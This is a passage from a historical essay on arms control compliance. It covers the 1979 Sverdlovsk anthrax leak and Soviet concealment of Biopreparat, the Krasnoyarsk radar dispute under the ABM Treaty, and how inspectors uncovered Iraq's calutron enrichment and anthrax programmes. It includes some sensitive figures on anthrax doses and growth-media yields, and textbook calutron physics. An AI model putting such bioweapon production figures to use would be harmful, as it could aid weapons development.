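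Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. They based the lower figure on the death rate of about 2 per cent in a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind. If half of all people would die after inhaling 8,000 spores, but some are far more vulnerable than others, a dose of nine spores would kill 2 per cent. About four billion spores released at the compound would have delivered that dose. Different assumptions about susceptibility gave a figure 150 times as large. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate. American analysts thought the release must have been pounds of anthrax.

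In the usual account of the accident, maintenance staff removed an air filter and nobody replaced it. This account is based on testimony rather than physical evidence. A retired counterintelligence officer told Alexander Pashkov, a journalist from the city, that the KGB had learned of the missing filter by tapping the laboratory's telephones. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, said that Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

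Genetic evidence has not settled the matter either. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed the bacterium's genome from the tissue of two victims and found no sign of genetic engineering. This is only weak evidence against weapons production at the compound, because the Soviet stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains in 1990. Weapons production remains the much more likely explanation, given Alibek's testimony and the later transfer of production work from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk.

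### What Pasechnik knew

The epidemic drew suspicion to one military institute but revealed nothing about Biopreparat, the much larger organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad since the mid-1970s, defected to Britain. The Spectator (1993) reports that officials offered him the post in 1975, when he was 38.

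Pasechnik told British intelligence how large the network was and described its work on genetically engineered germs, and the British passed the information to Washington. Satellites could not have provided this information, because his institute was one of many laboratories in its city and a photograph could not show that it belonged to the same secret programme as a drug factory in Kazakhstan. American intelligence on the programme had been poor until then. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, call it "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only a little better for the 1980s.

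A lone defector may exaggerate to please his hosts. The Guardian's obituary of Pasechnik (2001) says officials at first treated his information with caution because the West knew little about him.

The Soviet government took the defection seriously. Hoffman published an internal memorandum of 19 December 1989 on how to answer questions about Sverdlovsk. It records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes, and contains a hint that the military compound might have been involved.

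### Private protests

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest. They said their governments had information that the Soviet Union had a large, secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg puts the protest in mid-March, but Hoffman's date of 14 May is more convincing because Lev Zaikov sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme on 15 May, and Leitenberg himself dates the series of high-level appeals from May.

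A few days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, went sightseeing near Moscow with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a paper on what the American government knew. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. President Bush raised the subject with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July.

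In late July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply. On 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that, less than a year earlier, Shevardnadze had admitted to the Soviet legislature that a radar violated the ABM Treaty. The Americans had photographed that radar, but their evidence on biological weapons came from a man whose account Moscow could still deny.

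Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials privately pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to end the programme. Neither government has fully explained why it kept these complaints private, but both needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and arms reductions, and a public accusation could have weakened him against Soviet hardliners. But keeping the complaints private also allowed Soviet officials to go on lying without embarrassment at home or abroad.

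### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, Soviet officials allowed American and British experts to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts had prepared for the visit, and the experts found large production tanks that were clean and sterile, and laboratories stripped of equipment. The hosts met questions about the tanks' purpose with denials and evasions, and the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived.

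The visits alone could hardly have proved a violation, since a vaccine plant also has clean fermenters between batches. But the experts could compare what they saw with what Pasechnik had told them, and in light of his account a stripped laboratory looked like concealment. The visits therefore strengthened the case inside Western governments but produced nothing that would force an admission.

### The second defector

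Ken Alibek, then known as Kanatjan Alibekov, arrived in the United States in 1992 and confirmed the main points of Pasechnik's account. As first deputy director of Biopreparat, he had seen far more of the organisation than Pasechnik had from a single institute. His book *Biohazard* describes a system of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan's independence made it possible to check some of what Alibek said. In 1995 the country let American officials and scientists into Stepnogorsk, the plant he had once run, where they learned the full extent of the operation. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history gives the time as ten months.

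| Claim | Made by | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat developed weapons behind a civilian front | Both | Accounts from other former scientists; an admission by President Yeltsin |
| Stepnogorsk could produce anthrax on a huge scale | Alibek | American visit in 1995; estimates of the production time differ |
| Compound 19 produced anthrax industrially | Alibek | The 1994 study confirms a leak, but experts dispute its size |
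| The military planned to put germs on intercontinental missiles | Alibek | Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such system was ever completed |
| Ovchinnikov's memorandum persuaded the party leadership | Pasechnik | He had it from friends; no copy has surfaced |

Both men were reliable about the institutes and plants they had dealt with themselves, but less reliable about decisions in Moscow and the military's own weapons.

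### Yeltsin's admission

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the American accusations were right and that an accident at a military biological site had caused the epidemic. On 11 April he issued a decree promising that Russia would observe the BWC. In an interview published on 27 May, he said the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible.

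After the convention entered into force in March 1975, it took about five years for the first open accusation to be made, more than fourteen for a witness from inside the programme to come forward, and seventeen for an admission.

Yeltsin presented himself as someone his own officials had deceived. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said nobody had asked him. He also said he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, about the weapons work, and had believed that Andropov got the plant closed. Leitenberg, however, writes that the United States forced the admission out of him. Either way, the admission was valuable evidence, because Russia gained nothing by confessing to a violation its diplomats had denied for years. But Yeltsin gave few details, and the chairman of the committee he had set up to oversee disarmament soon said he doubted that the infection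 had come from the military site.

Another decree, issued on 4 April, promised pensions to the families of the dead. The survivors had apparently still not received the promised increases by 2001, but Meselson's team got the names it needed from the government's list of victims.

### The Trilateral process

Yeltsin had promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it. Leitenberg says that Yeltsin did neither, and that the officers who had advised him in January 1992 to continue it kept their posts. More scientists defected, and the American and British governments concluded that the work was still going on that September.

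In September 1992, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. The three governments agreed to visits to one another's biological sites, and Russia undertook to open its defence ministry's sites. These commitments went well beyond the requirements of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and, for the first time, offered access to the institutes at the centre of the Soviet programme.

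The visits to the military institutes never happened. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators "ran these negotiations into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, when the talks stopped. He also blames Yeltsin for losing interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. The Russian defence ministry had the most to lose from the visits, so its officials had good reason to let the talks fail. Russian officials might give other reasons, since reciprocal visits would also have exposed Western companies and defence laboratories.

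At the civilian sites, paying for access worked better than negotiating for it. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to peaceful work, and in return foreigners could visit and see what the scientists were doing. Outsiders so came to know the newer, nominally civilian part of the programme fairly well, but the older military part remained closed to them. Even Meselson's team held no interviews inside Compound 19.

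### Three closed institutes and a renewed denial

The defence ministry's three main biological institutes are at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). Leitenberg reported in 2014 that all three remained closed to international examination. He and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept parts of an offensive programme there, but added that the situation might be "better than might be feared". By 2016 Zilinskas was more worried, citing the continuing secrecy and Vladimir Putin's 2012 promise to develop weapons based on new technologies, including "genetic" ones. The promise may have been careless, since the article in which Putin made it listed genetic weapons alongside "psychophysical" ones, but Leitenberg notes that Putin never withdrew or clarified it.

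Since Putin came to power, Russian officials have gone back on Yeltsin's admission and now say the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Some in the military had never accepted the admission. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, deputy director of the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said that nobody at the Sverdlovsk base had fallen ill and that a single release would have killed all its victims within two or three days. The government's own list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19, and the 1994 study explains the late deaths. Yevstigneyev preferred the theory that somebody had staged the outbreak to discredit the institute. A version in which Western agents released the spores has since become more common in Russia.

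The American government still accuses Russia of violating the BWC. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a State Department finding that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to meet their biological weapons commitments. The finding came after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. The compliance report from the U.S. State Department (2025) again includes an entry on Russia under the convention, along with entries on China, North Korea and Iran.

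Russia rejects these reports as a whole. In April 2021 foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed that year's edition as "information noise" and complained that it lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Soviet diplomats said much the same about Sverdlovsk, which is a reason to distrust the denial but does not prove the present accusation.

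## Why did the Soviet Union build a forbidden radar that satellites could see?

While Biopreparat was doing weapons work inside ordinary-looking institutes, the Soviet Union was also building an early-warning radar in central Siberia that was much too large to hide. It stood at Abalakovo, near the town of Yeniseysk, but people in the West called it the Krasnoyarsk radar, after the big city to the south. Its receiver building was 86 metres high, and an American satellite photographed it in July 1983. Soviet officials did not deny that the radar existed, but for six years they gave a false account of its purpose.

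### Why early-warning radars had to face outward

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty let each side build new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the periphery of its territory and facing outward. According to the official commentary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the treaty, the aim was to keep such radars from helping to defend the interior. A coastal radar facing out to sea can warn of an attack, but it loses sight of the warheads once they pass over it. A radar far inland that faces across its own country could track them towards their targets and help direct interceptor missiles against them, a task known as battle management.

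The rule also gave each side advance notice of cheating. Large radars take years to build, so a government that wanted to defend its whole territory would have to start on them early, and its rival would see the construction. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, explained this reasoning to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

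An agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed either side to build large radars anywhere if they were for tracking objects in outer space. Whether a radar was legal therefore depended on its purpose as well as its location.

### 760 kilometres from the border

Analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) put the site about 760 kilometres from the nearest border.

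The radar was in the wrong place and faced the wrong way. The border was with Mongolia, to the south, but the antenna pointed north-east over Siberia. It looked across more than 2,500 miles (4,000 kilometres) of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

At least one Soviet official agreed in private. Vitaly Katayev (1986), the Central Committee staff member whose papers also cover the biological programme, wrote in a December note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He added that the Americans disputed the many explanations they had heard about monitoring space. Katayev was briefing his own superiors on a speech by a CIA official, so he had no reason to concede the point unless he thought it was true.

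### The cheaper site

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the decision to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved the next stage of its early-warning network. The radars already built or under construction left a gap to the north-east, through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire missiles. To close that gap legally, the Soviet Union needed a radar on its remote northern or eastern edge.

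One possible site was Norilsk, in the Arctic, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support construction. According to Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, there was much internal debate. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff swayed the decision towards the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air* adds that building a similar radar at Pechora, also in the far north, had put the planners off. Mind.ua is a weaker source, but its account is consistent with Podvig's dates, which show that the Pechora radar entered service about five years late.

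CIA analysts reached much the same explanation from outside. They concluded in a June 1986 memorandum that the radar closed the last gap in the network and that logistics and cost had determined its exact location. The memorandum's summary appears in the collection that Smith introduces in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*.

The inland site also had a military disadvantage, because the radar would detect missiles later. *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985) cites American officials who said Moscow would lose about six of the 22 minutes of warning it could otherwise expect before a submarine-launched missile hit. The CIA analysts thought the remaining time was comparable to what the other Soviet radars provided, and that in exchange Moscow could better predict where warheads would land.

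Soviet planners must have expected American satellites to find the radar. Podvig writes that they hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking station. Savel'yev and Detinov say that nobody imagined how serious the political consequences would be.

### A cover story that was partly true

The space-tracking story had some basis. Podvig says the radar would certainly also have tracked objects in space, and American early-warning radars did the same. According to Gelb, British officials who reviewed the intelligence called the Soviet explanation "plausible" in a preliminary report in January 1985, and some American experts also thought they could not rule it out. But both groups still believed that early warning was the most likely purpose.

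The design also suggested that the radar was for early warning. Its antennas were tilted at 20 degrees, like those of older Soviet early-warning radars, which could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it, while Soviet satellite-tracking radars used antennas at four different angles to cover the whole sky. The Krasnoyarsk radar also closely resembled the one at Pechora, which Soviet officials had acknowledged was for early warning, according to a Senate speech in *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions*. The speaker called the two radars identical, although the Pechora transmitter was 19 metres taller.

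Satellite pictures could show the radar's position, size and tilt, but not what its operators intended. American analysts worked out its purpose by comparing it with radars of the same basic type at other Soviet sites.

### Illegal, but how dangerous?

The analysts estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before they noticed it. The Reagan administration at first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, according to the 1985 newspaper article *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. By that year it had dropped the qualification. Prominent supporters of arms control, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, also rejected the Soviet explanation.

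The military threat was much more disputed. In July 1988 the national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent President Reagan *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, along with a letter from twenty senators who thought the radar was meant for battle management. They pointed to its high power, its position near Soviet missile bases and the warning time Moscow gave up by building it inland. Pentagon officials feared it could become part of a nationwide missile defence.

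The evidence for battle management was thin. The radar had no interceptors nearby and no protection against attack. Gordon (1986) reports in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, told Congress that such radars were large fixed targets and that nuclear explosions might also disrupt their signals. Gates said analysts disagreed about how suitable this one was for missile defence. Another CIA official said it could pass tracking data to other radars, but that this did not prove Moscow planned a nationwide system.

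Even as an early-warning station, the radar would have made only a modest difference. Podvig notes that the only American missiles that could exploit the gap were on Trident submarines in the Pacific, and that these were unlikely to be used in a disarming first strike because they could not reliably destroy protected military targets. The radar did more damage to the treaty, because it gave the Soviet Union a head start on the slowest part of building a missile defence. If Washington had accepted the claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space, either side could have used the same excuse to build more.

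### The visit and the halt to construction

In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who was campaigning against Soviet military secrecy, got permission to take three members of Congress to the site. The Los Angeles Times article *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* reports that the group, which included a physicist and an engineer, spent almost four hours there and took more than a thousand photographs, and that nobody tried to stop them.

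The visitors were struck by the poor construction, and some concluded that a radar built above ground could not be for battle management. *Radar enigma*, in the Christian Science Monitor, counters that radars do not work well underground. A congressional staff expert quoted in the article still considered early warning the most likely purpose. The visit could not settle what the Soviets intended, and Shultz later said it had only confirmed what Washington already knew.

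On 23 October Mikhail Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop building the radar for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling it. A month later Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed a memorandum on how to bargain over the radar, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which the National Security Archive has published. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They also proposed to keep complaining about two American radars.

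### Did the United States break the same rule?

The American radars were at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, where the United States had early-warning radars when it signed the treaty. In the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Neither place is on the periphery of American territory. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov told Shultz that the United States could lawfully have built such radars in Connecticut or Washington, but not in Greenland or England.

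Shultz replied that the treaty protected existing sites and allowed the parties to modernise them. The treaty's wording does not clearly settle this. Article VI(b) restricts radars that a party deploys "in the future", which could include a new radar on an old site. Article VII, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text, permits modernisation of "ABM systems or their components" but does not mention early-warning radars. Shevardnadze agreed that the treaty allowed modernisation but said these radars went beyond it. He offered to drop the complaint if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation, but Shultz did not take up the offer.

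The Soviet legal argument therefore deserved a serious answer. But the American radars were far from the territory that a nationwide American defence would have protected, and Washington was open about their purpose. Even if those radars violated the treaty, that would not have made the Krasnoyarsk radar lawful.

### Conversion or demolition

By the summer of 1988 the Reagan administration was debating whether to declare the radar a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. This would have let the United States suspend some or all of its obligations under the treaty. Supporters argued that if Washington would not act on so clear a case, it would never act on a less obvious one. Opponents replied that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and that a declaration without action would look weak. They added that it might also suggest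 the administration wanted to escape the treaty, and so provoke Congress into restricting Reagan's missile defence programme.

Gorbachev then offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze told Shultz that scientists could remove anything that broke the treaty and keep the rest, and asked why anyone would destroy a radar that science could use. Shultz feared that the Soviet Union could easily convert the site back. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, his advisers Nitze and Timbie recommended removing both antennas and the buildings that held them, though the power supply and other support structures might stay. That would restore the long construction time that the treaty relied on for advance notice.

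Reagan left office without declaring a material breach. In a diary entry of 18 January 1989, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that there was no time to change the finding. His administration had applied pressure another way, by refusing to conclude any new strategic arms agreement until Moscow resolved the violation. Gorbachev wanted such an agreement, so the unfinished radar now did him more harm than good.

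### Shevardnadze's admission

In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the new secretary of state, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning, that the Soviet Union had chosen its location for convenience and cost, and that it would dismantle the radar. On 23 October he told the Soviet legislature that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. The admission came more than six years after the American satellite found the radar and about ten years after the decision to build it.

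Shevardnadze said it had taken the leadership some time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining memorandum two years earlier. The memorandum set out the American charge in full, though it does not show exactly what he knew about the radar's purpose. Katayev had already told his superiors that the charge was correct. Shevardnadze also repeated the complaint about Greenland and England in the speech.

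The Soviet Union never finished or operated the radar. By October 1990 a Moscow newspaper was lamenting its demolition in an article headlined "Hitting a Secret Installation With a Sledgehammer", and FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991) translates readers' letters responding to it. The gap in early-warning coverage remained. In 2017 Russia was testing a new early-warning radar near Yeniseysk, and *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), from the state news agency Sputnik, presented it as the remedy. The inland site was lawful by then because the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

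## How did Iraq hide its weapons programmes, and how did inspectors find them?

Iraq, like the Soviet Union at Krasnoyarsk, did forbidden work in large buildings that satellites could photograph. Its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, stood about 20 miles south of Baghdad, and international inspectors visited it regularly. Intelligence services suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they missed most of a programme that may have employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put its value between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5–10 billion. The biological programme cost far less, and Iraq hid it for four years longer, while UN inspectors were in the country.

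### Which weapons were illegal?

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, so it breached its safeguards agreement by enriching uranium without telling the IAEA. Because it did so to make a bomb, it also breached the treaty.

The CWC did not exist in the 1980s, and Iraq did not join it until 2009. Iraq instead breached the Geneva Protocol, which it had ratified in 1931, by using gas against Iran. Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* describes how specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General verified one such attack, on 13 March 1984. Iraq's gas attacks on its own Kurdish citizens were not clearly a breach, since the Protocol covers only wars between states.

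Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, according to the *Compendium*, a history by UNMOVIC, the last UN inspection body to work in Iraq. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is expected not to undermine the treaty's purpose. Iraq plainly undermined the BWC's purpose when it filled bombs with anthrax in 1990, but it was not yet bound by the treaty's ban.

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and to declare everything it had within 15 days. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could also choose to inspect sites that Iraq had not declared. Iraq had to disclose and the inspectors had to verify,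 as UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) explains, so an incomplete declaration was itself a breach. Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit what it disclosed.

### The part of Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, claiming that Iraq would use it to make bomb material. According to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?*, the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, replied that inspectors or French technicians on the site would have detected secret work there "with very high probability". Eklund may well have been right about the reactor, but Iraq instead put its effort into enriching uranium in places that the inspectors had no routine reason to visit.

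Dimitri Perricos, who led an IAEA team in Iraq after the war, recalled that safeguards inspectors at Tuwaitha had seen only two reactors, a small store and a laboratory-scale fuel plant. Most of the secret development work took place in a newer part of the site "where safeguards inspectors had never been before", he said in remarks quoted by the Washington Institute. From 1982 to mid-1987, Iraq tried to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion in three large buildings there. Staff were uneasy about working at a site that Israel had already bombed, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

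The inspectors did their job, which was to check that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was still there. IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that the first post-war team quickly located most of this material at Tuwaitha. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated, highly enriched fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. A state could thus pass an honest audit of its declared uranium while enriching other uranium nearby.

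Iraq also benefited from looking like an ordinary customer for nuclear technology. In a review of a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, Asmussen notes that both countries received foreign assistance, some of it from the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear science.

### A method from 1943

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, but a bomb needs the rarer uranium-235. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so they have to be separated by their slight difference in mass. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses machines called calutrons.

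A calutron turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms, accelerates them through the same voltage and sends them through a magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bends each atom's path into an arc whose radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass. Uranium-235 is about 1.3 per cent lighter than uranium-238, so its arc has a radius about 0.6 per cent smaller. If the heavier atoms travel round a half circle with a radius of one metre, the lighter ones land about 1.3 centimetres away, in a separate collector. Each machine collects very little uranium-235, so a weapons programme needs many machines, with huge magnets and a large supply of electricity.

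American scientists used this process to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, a newspaper article in Green Left, reports that the United States gave up the method in 1947 and declassified it in 1949. Analysts who looked for a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s therefore looked for centrifuges, which were far more efficient and depended on specialised parts that exporting governments watched. Few expected a government with Iraq's oil money to choose an obsolete method. However, it suited a government that wanted to avoid attention, because the principles were public and engineers could build much of the equipment from ordinary industrial goods.

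At least one outsider, the physicist Gsponer, claims in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. He did not write a report about it until 1995, four years after inspectors had found the machines, so it is hard to know how firm his conclusion was at the time.

### Particles, a convoy and a car park

The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and found cooperative hosts and damaged buildings. Within weeks, an Iraqi defector had told American officials about the electromagnetic programme, inspectors had wiped surfaces at Tuwaitha and laboratories had found microscopic uranium particles whose composition did not match anything Iraq had declared. Satellite pictures had also shown lorries moving large objects between sites.

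In late June the pictures led inspectors to an army barracks, but Iraqi officials refused to let them in. A few days later, at another military site, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while the team filmed a convoy carrying the equipment away. The team's photographs showed calutrons in crates.

In response, Iraq issued a new declaration on 7 July, admitting that it had worked on four methods of enrichment, including the electromagnetic one, but calling the work a "peaceful nuclear programme". In legal terms, Iraq was admitting a breach of safeguards but denying the more serious breach of the NPT. The IAEA's board found Iraq in violation of its safeguards agreement that month.

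Inspectors needed documents to prove that the uranium was for a bomb. In September the sixth IAEA team, led by David Kay, searched offices in Baghdad without warning and found papers on weapon design. Iraqi soldiers surrounded the inspectors in a car park and demanded the papers back. The inspectors refused and stayed for four days, talking to journalists by satellite telephone, until Iraq let them leave with the papers. The documents described an implosion device, in which explosives squeeze a ball of uranium until a chain reaction starts.

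Kay and Davis estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb. This is one inspector's estimate, and Iraq would still have had to make the material into a working weapon. But Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Unclear Physics*, the history that Asmussen reviewed, also judges that Iraq "almost managed it", while Libya did not come close. In the summer of 1992, inspectors supervised the destruction of a building at Al Atheer, the centre for weapon design (IAEA, *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*).

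### A trade office as cover

Iraq's biological programme left inspectors much less to find. In April and May 1991 Iraq declared no biological facilities, materials or activities. That August it admitted to research at one site, Salman Pak, according to the United Nations (2003). CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016) records that the second biological team visited ten places that autumn, including a blood bank and vaccine plants, and found no weapons. Before the first biological team arrived, Iraqi staff had scrubbed the buildings, burnt the air filters and rehearsed their cover story.

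Iraq had cleaned Al Hakam, its main production plant, but kept it. The United Nations (2005) reports that the plant was in the desert, about 60 kilometres from Baghdad, because Salman Pak was too close to the city for safe large-scale work. After the war, Al Hakam's staff worked on animal-feed protein and biological pesticides, which would explain why the plant had so many fermenters.

Iraq's disguise was vulnerable because the country had bought its supplies abroad. From mid-1987 it bought them through an import office known as TSMID. The office officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade, but its staff worked for the Technical Research Centre, an organisation with roots in the security services that had just taken over the biological work. UNMOVIC quotes an Iraqi order from January 1986 that TSMID "will be the civilian cover" for the centre. The money was easier to hide because Hussein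 Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who was in charge from 1987, approved spending personally, without a committee or an audit, and only the president could question him.

The foreign companies that sold to TSMID kept their own records, however, which Iraq could not burn.

### 195 years of hospital supplies

Laboratories grow bacteria on powdered nutrients called growth media. Late in 1994, UNSCOM discovered that TSMID had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, supposedly for the Ministry of Health. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals usually buy packs of 100 to 500 grams, according to the Middle East Policy Council.

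Iraq said the growth media were for diagnosing disease and that TSMID had ordered too much by mistake. But according to Iraq's own declarations, set out by the Federation of American Scientists, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year. The imports of 1988 alone, nearly 39,000 kilograms, would have lasted at least 195 years, while the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five. The shipments also did not include the types that hospitals needed most often.

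Iraqi officials had prepared an explanation for the missing growth media. In 1991 they transferred leftover stock to the state medical supplier, Kimadia, and drew up papers showing that the rest had gone to hospitals in outlying regions. Riots had broken out in those regions, so nobody could trace it. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that, since Iraq could show no legitimate use for the media, there was a high risk that it had used them to make biological weapons. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that by July the dispute was over 17 tonnes. That is roughly the difference between the 39 tonnes and the 22 tonnes that UNSCOM later found and destroyed.

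On 1 July 1995, in a short oral presentation, Iraqi officials admitted that they had run an offensive programme and had used the growth media to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. They still denied having put either into a weapon. The accounting of the media could not disprove this, because it could show that bacteria had been grown in large quantities but not what had happened to the product.

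Iraq then had to explain the missing media kilogram by kilogram. The figures below for the four main types come from its 1997 declaration and are shown with UNSCOM's estimate of the shortfall.

| Growth medium (kg) | Imported, says Iraq | Used to make agents, says Iraq | Lost, says Iraq | Left in 1991, says Iraq | Missing at least, says UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
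| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures for its bacterial growth media balanced almost perfectly. For casein, 7,074, 145 and 10,335 add up to exactly 17,554. This was suspicious because Iraq had hardly any records to base the figures on. Its officials had estimated how much anthrax and toxin they made, calculated how much media that would have required, and apparently chosen the losses to fill the gap. For instance, they said most of the lost peptone had been stolen from a schoolhouse where they had stored it during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that no media had ever been there.

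UNSCOM added up the imports it knew about, including orders Iraq had not declared, then subtracted what Iraq said it had used or lost and what inspectors had destroyed. For peptone, it did not accept Iraq's claim of theft. Known peptone imports included the 1,500 kilograms Iraq declared and an undeclared order of 100 kilograms. Subtracting the 45 kilograms Iraq said it had used for agents and the 470 that inspectors may have destroyed leaves almost 1,100 kilograms. The amount destroyed was uncertain because many containers were open or wrongly labelled, and it could have been as low as 200 kilograms.

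Even quantities of yeast extract that are small beside 39 tonnes can produce large volumes of anthrax spores. Iraq said it had used 185 kilograms to make 8,445 litres, or about 22 grams a litre. UNSCOM calculated that the missing 520 kilograms would be enough for 26,000 litres, which implies 20 grams a litre, close to Iraq's own figure. This is the most that the missing extract could have supported. It does not show that anyone grew the spores, which would also have required other ingredients and free fermenters.

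The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the 2003 invasion. A former member of the programme told the group that about 550 kilograms of the "lost" peptone had gone into anthrax that Iraq made before 1991 and never declared. He was only one witness, but his account would explain half the missing peptone without any hidden store. In 2002, American intelligence had wrongly treated the missing peptone as a sign that Iraq might still have such a store.

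### What Hussein Kamel's defection changed

On 7 August 1995, five weeks after Iraq's admission about its biological programme, Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan, where he received asylum. He had run Iraq's now-banned weapons programmes for long periods. Days earlier, Iraq had given UNSCOM what it called a full, final and complete account of its biological work, still denying any weapons, and had threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

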